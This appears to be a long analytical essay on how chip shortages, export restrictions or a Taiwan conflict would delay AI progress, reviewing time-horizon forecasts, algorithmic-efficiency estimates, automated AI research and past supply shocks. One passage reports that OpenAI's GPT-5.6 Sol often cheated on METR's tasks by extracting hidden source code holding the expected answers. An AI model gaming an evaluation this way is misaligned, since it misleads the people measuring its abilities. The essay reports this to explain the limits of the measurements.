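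Some older evidence suggests that more computing power leads to better algorithms. Epoch AI noted that in chess programs and in software for solving logic and scheduling problems, better algorithms had contributed about as much as better hardware. The similar contributions make sense if faster machines let researchers run more experiments, or if some methods start to work only at large scale. They would be an odd coincidence if algorithms came from theoretical insight alone.

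The delay in the example above is much shorter if algorithms would have improved just as fast with fewer chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizon and compute for the other 54%, and allows for an algorithmic share from 31% to 71%. With the 46% estimate, halving the growth of compute removes only half of compute's 54% contribution. The doubling time rises from 7 months to 9.6, and the milestone six doublings away arrives 16 months late instead of 42. Across the full range of shares, the delay runs from 7 to 22 months.

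Adding human researchers changes much less. Whitfill and colleagues find that if hiring continues at its recent pace, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The next section covers whether human or AI researchers can make up for missing compute.

### When AI speeds up its own development

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a larger model, which its developers run many times with different settings to get a range of dates. Like the smaller model, it multiplies training compute by software efficiency and assumes diminishing returns as software improves. But its research effort has several inputs: compute for experiments, human and AI coding labour, and what the developers call research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

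The model tracks progress through a series of milestones. An Automated Coder can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researcher's taste, so it can run AI research without people. Superintelligence exceeds the best humans by a wide margin at nearly all mental work. To estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, the December 2025 version extends METR's trend to a chosen time horizon and calculates the effective compute needed to reach it.

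A compute slowdown causes a different delay in this model than in the proportional one, partly because of the shape of the horizon trend. Its developers think each doubling will take less effective compute than the last, because an AI that eventually beats humans at tasks of every length must have an infinite time horizon. Suppose the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Six doublings then take 33 months, so halving the pace delays the milestone by another 33 months, compared with 42 if every doubling were equally hard. The difference is larger for more distant milestones. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 70 months in total, so halving the pace can never cause a delay of more than 70 months, whereas in the proportional model the delay keeps growing as milestones get harder.

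The feedback loop can lengthen or shorten a delay. A slowdown before coding is automated also postpones the AI systems that would have sped up research, which delays later milestones too. Once those systems exist, they can keep improving software even if the chip supply stops growing, but their effect shrinks as experiments become the bottleneck.

Whether AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips depends mainly on how fast AI's research taste improves. With median settings, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, and the acceleration would fade without more compute. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, so a chip restriction that began after full automation would cause far less delay.

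The December version underestimated the effect of sudden cuts in computing power. It applied each software improvement to all the training compute a company had ever used, including compute used before the improvement existed. Taking away most of the company's chips barely changed that total. The developers corrected this in mid-2026 by letting each improvement multiply only the compute used after it.

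In the corrected version, a company that loses nine-tenths of its R&D compute progresses about six times more slowly than one that keeps all its chips but gets no new ones, assuming both have a fixed workforce. It would need about six years to make the progress the other makes in one. Six is the median estimate, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

The slowdown is less than tenfold because research effort falls by less than compute does. It is still large because a company with fewer chips needs better software to reach the same level of ability, and further improvements to better software are harder to find. If compute falls by a factor N, research effort falls by a factor m, and b measures how quickly improvements get harder, then approximately

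slowdown = (m × N^b)^(1 ÷ (1 + b))

For example, if a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort 3.5-fold and b is 1, progress slows by a factor of the square root of 35, or about 5.9. When b is close to zero, progress slows only by the 3.5-fold loss of research effort. When b is very large, software can hardly improve further, and the slowdown approaches tenfold.

The developers acknowledge that many of these settings are guesses. They estimated how strongly progress depends on experiment compute by polling AI researchers. Changes in how they treat compute have also shifted their forecasts. The December version puts a superhuman coder about five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. Roughly one of those years comes from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and another from adding experiment compute to the model. Two more come from assuming that early AI systems speed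 up research less.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) still forecasts rapid automation, even with a simpler model and deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. That date assumes that compute and algorithms keep growing at their current rates, and a chip restriction would change that.

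### The forecasts against the measurements of 2026

The Whitfill forecast relies on a seven-month doubling time, which soon looked out of date. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks, up from 170. Of the 228, 31 take people eight hours or more. The doubling time for 2019 to 2025 was still 196 days, but it was 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, as the old set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

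Compute growth didn't speed up to match. Growth in new AI computing capacity slowed after 2023, and OpenAI's spending kept to roughly its earlier pace. The proportional rule depends on a fixed ratio between the growth rates of the horizon and compute, and that ratio changes if the horizon starts growing faster while compute does not.

The discrepancy may be temporary. One explanation is that from 2024 developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. It had used little compute until then, so developers could increase it much faster than their total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, predicts that the pace will drop again in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of compute spending. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures gave the same explanation in December 2025 and thought a slowdown within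 a year or two was more likely than not.

A faster trend shortens the estimated delay even when the rule stays the same. For a milestone six doublings away, halving the growth of compute has these effects:

| Doubling time before the slowdown | Arrival on trend | Arrival after the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.5 years | 7 years | 3.5 years |
| 131 days | 2.2 years | 4.3 years | 2.2 years |
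| 89 days | 1.5 years | 2.9 years | 1.5 years |

The table assumes that all of the growth follows total compute. If compute accounts only for the old 196-day trend, and the extra speed since 2023 has another cause that continues, the delay in the middle row is about 13 months.

Later results haven't clearly settled which trend is right. METR's new estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, is 3.6 hours. Doubling every seven months from there gives just under 9 hours by May 2026, while doubling every 131 days gives about 15. Metavert reports 12 hours for the public frontier, which falls between the two. The uncertainty in the GPT-5 estimate alone, from 2 to 8 hours, is wide enough to fit either trend.

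In response to the faster trend, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 in his colleague Eli Lifland's. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. His median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. No change in chip supply caused these shifts of a year and a half, which are as large as many of the delays a forecaster might attribute to a restriction.

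By mid-2026 the group had shifted most weight from time horizon to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo puts this at 2 today and thinks an Automated Coder corresponds to about 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months if it doubles every five months. This calculation doesn't include compute, so on its own it can't predict the effect of a shortage. The full model first has to convert uplift into effective compute, and the conversion depends on the same uncertain settings as before.

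The feedback loop is also hard to check independently. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Globaia, METR concluded that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal.

### Forecasting past the end of the scale

METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people that long. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the rest. A working month is about 167 hours, so the dates of 2029 and 2033 for month-long tasks refer to a level of ability about ten times beyond what METR can measure reliably.

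The scale works poorly near its upper end, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those attempts left out, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. It considers none of these figures robust. On the seven-month trend, the lowest and highest are more than two and a half years apart, so the choice of how to count cheating could hide the effect of a serious chip shortage or be mistaken for it.

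The shape of the trend is uncertain for similar reasons. METR found that an exponential fitted its original data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It sees no sign of the levelling-off that an S-shaped curve would eventually show, but small differences in the early data can put the top of such a curve almost anywhere. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with other statistical models and questions what the trend estimates. The choice of curve moves forecast dates by years. With Kokotajlo's December settings, replacing the accelerating trend with an exponential delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

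Some of these errors cancel when a forecaster subtracts one date from another. If METR's tasks make every model look twice as capable as it is, the baseline and restricted dates both shift in the same direction. Errors in the trend's speed or curvature do not cancel, because they change how much slow growth lies between today and the milestone.

### One company's spending plan

The compute path in the Whitfill forecast is also dated, because it came from projections that OpenAI had made by September 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Higher revenue does not guarantee more chips, but it weakens the case that spending will flatten after 2028.

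OpenAI was also a questionable stand-in for the frontier. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The logarithm of Anthropic's spending grows about a quarter faster than that of OpenAI's. If R&D compute grows at the same rate as spending, the proportional rule predicts that the time horizon of Anthropic's models will also grow about a quarter faster.

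Whitfill and colleagues call their scenario primarily illustrative, and the seven-year figure is best treated that way. They chose OpenAI because it had the most data on both compute and time horizon. But if OpenAI slowed down in 2028 while Anthropic kept growing, the global delay might be zero. To estimate a global delay, a forecaster needs a compute path for each leading developer and an account of how rivals respond to one another. A later section discusses a two-country model that attempts this.

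## Can better algorithms make up for missing chips?

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a developer that cannot get more chips can still progress by improving its algorithms. But developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. A chip shortage may therefore slow algorithmic progress too.

This can change a delay by years. Suppose a developer's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and, at the current pace, the developer will reach some milestone in three years. A restriction then lets it keep its chips but not add any. The delay depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, and on whether it keeps falling at that rate without new chips:

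| Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay if methods improve as fast as before | Delay if they improve half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2½ years | 8 years |
| 10-fold | 14 months | 5.4 years |
| 60-fold | 8 months | 4.3 years |

"Half as fast" again refers to growth in logarithms. In this example, the delay differs by less than two years between threefold and sixtyfold progress, while halving the pace of progress adds three and a half to five and a half years.

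### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues, who analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, halved about every eight months. The estimate is very uncertain. With updated data, its 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, according to Ho's review of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Whitfill and colleagues got about 3.5-fold a year from their model of time horizons.

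The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, a Californian institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, grouped models by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each score, it tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach it. Between 2023 and 2025, that amount fell 16-fold a year at the median score and almost 60-fold a year in a weighted average across scores.

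These studies measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up, meaning how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match a level of capability already reached. Catch-up can be very fast because a small model can learn from a larger one's outputs, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability while using about 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which had to exist first. If a restriction stopped leading developers from training larger models, followers would soon have nothing new to distil, and even a sixtyfold rate of catch-up wouldn't make the first system to reach a milestone arrive sooner.

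MIRI's figure also includes gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers adapt a model to particular tasks, but leaves out most of the compute spent on it. It also leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer questions. Both omissions make recent models look more efficient.

The method is also sensitive to single models. At one score level, the compute needed appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 reached that level first, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute about a week later, too soon for algorithmic progress to explain the drop. After a critic objected to the influence of Grok 3 and one other model, MIRI left both out. The weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so outliers don't explain the whole difference from the threefold estimate.

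Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which benchmark score is chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that a hard enough target makes algorithms seem responsible for nearly all progress, because older methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach it. Even estimates that agree may not confirm one another, because they can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of about three- to fourfold improvement a year, but one is for the compute needed for training and another is for the price of running a finished model.

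Ho's best guess, counting post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's forecast for catch-up is twentyfold, with an interval from twofold to 200-fold. All these rates come from years when compute was growing quickly, so none directly shows what would happen if that growth stopped.

### What it took to find 36 improvements

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of MIRI estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop the methods in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in these models or their predecessors, ranging from new network designs to ways of spreading a training run over many chips. For each innovation, he estimated the total number of operations used to train all the models in the original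 paper. He also recorded the total speed of the hardware.

Some important ideas took little computation to find. The experiments behind the Transformer, the network design used in most current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Eight H100s running at 30% of peak speed could repeat them in about five hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations to develop, because they carry out the same calculation more efficiently and researchers only had to test their speed. Such tests can still require a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

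Algorithmic innovations have become more expensive to develop. Among those that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold a year. Both grew faster than the amount of compute a dollar buys, so researchers were spending more on each innovation as well as getting more compute for their money.

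Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If the trends continue, however, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might begin to have an effect.

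The catalogue understates how much compute it takes to find new methods. Papers seldom report failed experiments, and many leave out later tests of whether a method still works in a large model. Those tests matter because, as Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described, many ideas look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. Final training runs use only a small part of a developer's R&D compute, which leaves a lot for work that never appears in a paper.

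Barnett also left out the unpublished methods of closed companies and post-training, which has since become much more important. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Ho thinks that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. If so, researchers working under a GPT-2 cap could not have found out that reasoning training works, even if they had thought of it.

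On the other hand, researchers with few chips would run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and look for methods that need less computing power. Barnett's count doesn't include these changes, so it may overstate how many innovations a cap would have prevented. For a company at the frontier, though, leaving out failures and large-scale tests is probably the bigger error.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

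Barnett's count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer, so a cap that allowed half of the innovations might have preserved most of the gains or very few of them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the size of the gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced a small Transformer's modern components one at a time and calculated how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most components had improved efficiency less than twofold, and all of them together less than tenfold. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total improvement of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

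The size of the models explains much of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. They extrapolated this trend to the large training runs of 2023 and estimated that an early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text multiplied efficiency by another 3.7. Together these two changes account for 88% of the total gain the study could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

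The Transformer took little compute to invent, but most of the benefit went to companies that could train much larger models. If compute stopped growing, developers would keep the efficiency they already had but lose the further gains from using the same methods at larger scale, which past estimates counted as algorithmic progress. They might also overlook good new ideas, because a method that helps mainly in large models shows little benefit in small tests.

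The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the runs to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results. Ho adds that AI systems recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if the gains came from methods that depend on scale.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that most of developers' efficiency gains came from better training text. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a model design and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest, and the newest design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, about half the rate that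 Ho and colleagues had found. Patel and Han attribute part of the difference to methods that help only at larger scales.

A chip shortage might reduce gains from data less than gains from scale, since researchers can test ways of filtering text on small models. But Patel and Han suspect that filtering helps large models less, because they have enough capacity to learn from poor text too. Developers also can't keep filtering the same web pages forever. The two sets of experiments suggest that methods would improve more slowly if compute stopped growing. That makes the longer delays in the table above more plausible, although neither team tested anything close to a frontier model.

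### Can researchers replace experiments?

A company with few chips could hire more researchers, or use AI systems to do researchers' work, hoping to choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

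A standard formula for research effort, with equal weights on research compute K and labour L, is

effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

When σ is exactly 1, effort is the square root of K × L. Starting with K and L both equal to 1 gives these results:

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Labour needed to offset losing nine-tenths of compute |
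|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | No amount is enough |

With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research effort. If nine-tenths of the compute were lost, unlimited labour could bring effort back to only a fifth of its original level.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute would be good substitutes.

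But frontier models also grew, so an experiment that was once near frontier scale no longer is. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

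The data can't show which estimate is right, because there are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, so the number of frontier experiments, the key quantity in the second estimate, hardly varies in their data. The first estimate also has problems. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of frontier models to the equation should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. In one check, a different way of calculating compute prices lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

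### Acceleration without more chips

σ matters most if AI systems take over AI research, because each gain in efficiency would then let the same chips do more research. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute caps research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. They consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off the same acceleration without AI.

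If σ is above 1, the outcome depends on the returns to research, meaning how many times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. With returns above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, of the research organisation Forethought, estimate returns of between 1 and 4. Other published central estimates run from about 0.8 to 1.9. Davidson and Eth argue that some of these are too low because they are based on efficiency improving only threefold a year.

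Ho agrees that threefold is too low, but thinks the same estimates also contain an error in the other direction. They count efficiency gains from training larger models as the result of research, and those gains would stop if the chip supply stopped growing. He now considers runaway progress less likely than he did before reviewing the evidence. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at about 15%.

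Another possible limit is data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow an acceleration without stopping it. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of its researchers on a paper they co-wrote, considers bottlenecks in data, training, experiments and the compute that runs AI researchers. The two researchers find none of the evidence overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

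Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* presents a model in which AI has to learn to do a growing share of research tasks and each chip has to do more of that work over time. If AI learned new tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed number of chips would be divided among more tasks. The tasks left to human researchers would limit progress if AI became more efficient but learned no new ones.

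Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and progress accelerates only if both are above 1. When he allows for uncertainty in the inputs, it accelerates in 49% of simulations. That share is zero in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest and 85% in the fifth where it grows fastest. He doesn't treat 49% as a probability. His model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration, and the true odds with a fixed stock of chips are probably lower.

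### How much of the research AI already does

AI systems now do much of the practical work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. In March, the median answer among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In one project, AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Using about $18,000 of compute, the agents closed 97% of a measured performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23%. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

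Overall progress has sped up less than individual output. Globaia reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models in October 2026 at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times was also plausible. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. But compute was still growing, so this doesn't show that AI could have produced the same speedup with a fixed stock of chips.

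These figures also aren't enough to determine σ. If AI has quadrupled the labour available for research, the formula above implies that effort has grown by a factor of 2.25 when σ is 2, 2 when it is 1, and 1.6 when it is 0.5. All three fall within METR's range. The predictions differ clearly only for much larger increases in labour.

Suppose AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress without new chips. If the compute needed had been falling threefold a year, the developer in the first table would then reach its milestone in about 2¾ years, slightly sooner than the three years it had expected with new chips. The restriction would still delay it by about ten months compared with having both the AI speedup and new chips. But AI systems that do research also need chips. Once they do nearly all the research, a company that lost nine-tenths of its chips would lose nine-tenths of both its labour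 and its experiments, and its research effort would fall tenfold whatever the value of σ.

σ would then determine how research effort recovered. Tadepalli uses one estimate that the compute needed to run a model of a given ability falls about 3.2-fold a year. If that rate continued after the loss, the remaining chips could run as many AI researchers as before after two years. Research effort would return to its old level after about three years if σ were 2 and four years if σ were 1. If σ were 0.5, research effort could not exceed a fifth of that level until the company obtained more chips.

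## How much would a sudden loss of chip production slow AI?

Fires, floods and power failures have suddenly cut the supply of memory chips and disk drives several times. *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, was an early attempt to use such accidents to judge how fragile progress in computing is. Branwen argued that fabs had become so expensive and so few that governments could slow AI by regulating them. None of his cases involves AI chips, but they show that trouble at one plant can disrupt a whole market. They also show how easily a forecaster can blame an accident for a slowdown that had other causes.

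### A resin fire and two power failures

In July 1993 an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, stopped production of an epoxy resin that memory makers used to package their chips. The plant had supplied at least 60% of the world's needs, and by one account more than 90%. Within four weeks the spot price of memory rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte. The price for large computer makers rose less, from $37 in May to $55.

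Yet the fire is better evidence of how buyers panic than of how much output an accident destroys. The industry found plenty of alternatives to the resin within a week. The memory shortage lasted until the end of 1995, but it had begun to develop before the explosion, and the analyst Jim Handy, whom Branwen quotes, attributes its length to other factors.

Two brief power disruptions at Toshiba's flash memory plants caused large losses of output. In December 2010 the voltage at one plant dipped for about 0.07 seconds. Toshiba had the plant fully running again in two days, but it lost 20% of its output for the quarter, equal to about 18 days of production. One faulty step can ruin a wafer that has been in production for weeks, so most of the loss was probably unfinished wafers. World output of flash memory fell by 7.5%. In June 2019 a 13-minute power cut at a plant that Toshiba shared with Western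 Digital reduced the world's flash memory output for the quarter by about 16%.

A loss of that size, 4% of a year's production, would hardly delay AI. If the installed stock of AI chips were growing 2.5-fold a year, losing 4% of the year's new chips would set the stock back by about ten days. A serious delay would require plants to stay closed for much longer, as they did in Thailand in 2011.

### Did the Thai floods set disk drives back two years?

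In October 2011, floods hit a region with about a quarter of the world's hard drive manufacturing capacity. Western Digital restarted one plant in December, others stayed closed until March 2012, and worldwide shipments did not recover until September 2012.

Branwen measured the floods' damage against the earlier trend in prices, assuming that the price of disk storage halves every 12 months. In March 2011 he had paid $51 for a 1.5-terabyte drive, or $34 a terabyte, so a terabyte should have cost $17 a year later. In March 2012 a 3-terabyte drive cost $200, or $67 a terabyte, about four times the trend price. A factor of four is two halvings, so he concluded that the floods had set progress back two years.

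This estimate depends heavily on a single purchase and an assumed trend. Branwen's drive was one of the cheapest on sale. He paid 3.4 cents a gigabyte in early 2011, when Backblaze, a backup company that buys drives in bulk, was paying five or six cents on average. Backblaze's average cost per gigabyte had fallen by only 45% in the previous two years, or halved about every 28 months. On that slower trend, Branwen's method would give a setback of more than three years, because the market would need longer to undo a doubling of prices.

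Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell to a low of four cents in September 2011, rose as high as six cents after the floods, and returned to four cents in September 2013. This two-year delay is a simpler measurement because it doesn't depend on the earlier price trend.

But the floods probably did not cause all of that delay, since shipments recovered a year before prices did. Mergers are one likely reason prices took the extra year. The industry had shrunk from scores of manufacturers to three, and the two largest were still absorbing big acquisitions. A manufacturer with fewer competitors has less reason to cut prices when supply returns. Mergers may also have made the floods more damaging by concentrating production in fewer places.

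Technical limits and weak demand explain the slow fall in hard drive prices in later years better than the floods do. In 2011, new 3-terabyte drives became cheaper per gigabyte than 2-terabyte drives within a few months. By 2017, 6-terabyte drives had been on sale for at least three years but still cost much more per gigabyte than 4-terabyte drives. Backblaze wondered whether customers already had enough storage. Its costs fell by only 26% in the two years to January 2017, and flood damage from 2011 can hardly explain so slow a decline.

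Branwen's forecasts went wrong for the same reason. He expected prices to start halving every year again from their new, higher level, so that a dollar would buy 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought only 33. The floods probably set the industry back about a year, and other causes account for much of the rest of the shortfall. Anyone who compares AI after a war with a pre-war trend would face the same problem.

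### What a war or blockade over Taiwan would remove

Bloomberg Economics modelled several scenarios for Taiwan in February 2026. In one, China blockades the island, the world loses access to its chips, and output of smartphones and other advanced electronics falls by 60%. Taiwan has 62% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips (processors rather than memory) and 31% of the capacity for less advanced ones.

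In Bloomberg Economics' scenario of a war between China and the United States, China also stops exporting chips, and fighting disrupts ports in Japan, South Korea and South-East Asia. Output of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75%, and the world economy shrinks by 9.6% in the first year. Bloomberg Economics thinks the fighting might last a few months but models a full year for simplicity.

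The 60% and 75% figures are based on the assumption that factories cut output in proportion to their chip supply. They don't measure the loss of AI chips specifically, which would probably be greater. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the advanced logic chips that AI needs at about 90%. The lower figure of 62% covers a broader class of chips, some of which come from South Korea. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* cites industry figures for 2022 in which Taiwan had 69% of production on processes finer than 10 nanometres and South Korea had the other 31%.

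A war could also cut off memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Bloomberg Economics expects that a war would shrink South Korea's economy by 23%, more than any other it lists except Taiwan's. Without that memory, even wafers made far from the fighting might not become finished AI chips.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, expect an invasion to reduce TSMC's output for AI drastically for many years. They list reasons why fabs could stay closed after the fighting stopped, including damage, a lack of skilled staff and missing supplies from abroad. Even if every fab survived, fear of another war might discourage investment in new ones.

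### What could factories elsewhere supply?

TSMC had one of its six planned Arizona fabs running by May 2026. The Stimson Center reports that the fab's yields, the share of chips that work, were high. Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025) reports that the company planned to open its next Arizona plant sooner than expected and to make more advanced chips in Japan. The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40% of US demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. Taiwan's government has called moving 40% of capacity impossible.

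A single fab could matter more to AI than its share of world output suggests, because AI chips use relatively few wafers. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the four big American chip designers used about 380,000 advanced wafers in 2025, or roughly 32,000 a month. A hypothetical fab that made 20,000 wafers a month and sold them all to AI companies could have met more than 60% of that need.

Packaging would be a tighter limit in 2026, because at the start of the year TSMC still had to send its Arizona wafers to Taiwan for packaging. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) finds that packaging orders are spilling over from TSMC to SPIL, Amkor and Intel. But SPIL is also Taiwanese, so in a blockade AI companies would depend mainly on Amkor and Intel.

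AI companies could also turn to Samsung and Intel for processors. If the world lost 62% of its cutting-edge logic capacity, AI companies would need roughly a quarter of the remaining 38%, because AI chips took only about 10% of advanced logic wafers in 2025. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried in 2023 that AI companies would have to bid against Apple and other makers of very profitable products. AI companies are in a much stronger position now. High-performance computing, which includes AI, brings TSMC more than three times as much revenue as smartphones do.

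Buying the capacity would not be enough, however, because a logic chip from one manufacturer is not a direct substitute for a chip from another, as CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* points out. Nvidia would have to adapt its design to Samsung's process, order new masks and wait for yields to improve. Samsung would have to get out of existing contracts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes a severe shortage of 3-nanometre wafers even with TSMC running at full capacity, and TrendForce considers Samsung and Intel to be behind TSMC at 3 nanometres.

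AI companies could plausibly lose 80% to 90% of their planned chip supply in the first year. Even if chips from Taiwan stayed unavailable, the companies might recover a good part of that supply within two or three years by using manufacturing capacity that now makes chips for phones and PCs.

### Twenty months, fifteen years or decades?

Published estimates of the damage differ enormously, partly because they measure different things:

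| Estimate | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Time for other firms to catch up with TSMC | Rivals can get equipment, staff and money |
| Perhaps 15 years | Time that world chip output stays at early-2000s levels | Taiwan's chip industry is gone, along with its suppliers and know-how |
| Decades | Time to build alternative sources of supply | Governments have limited money and political will |
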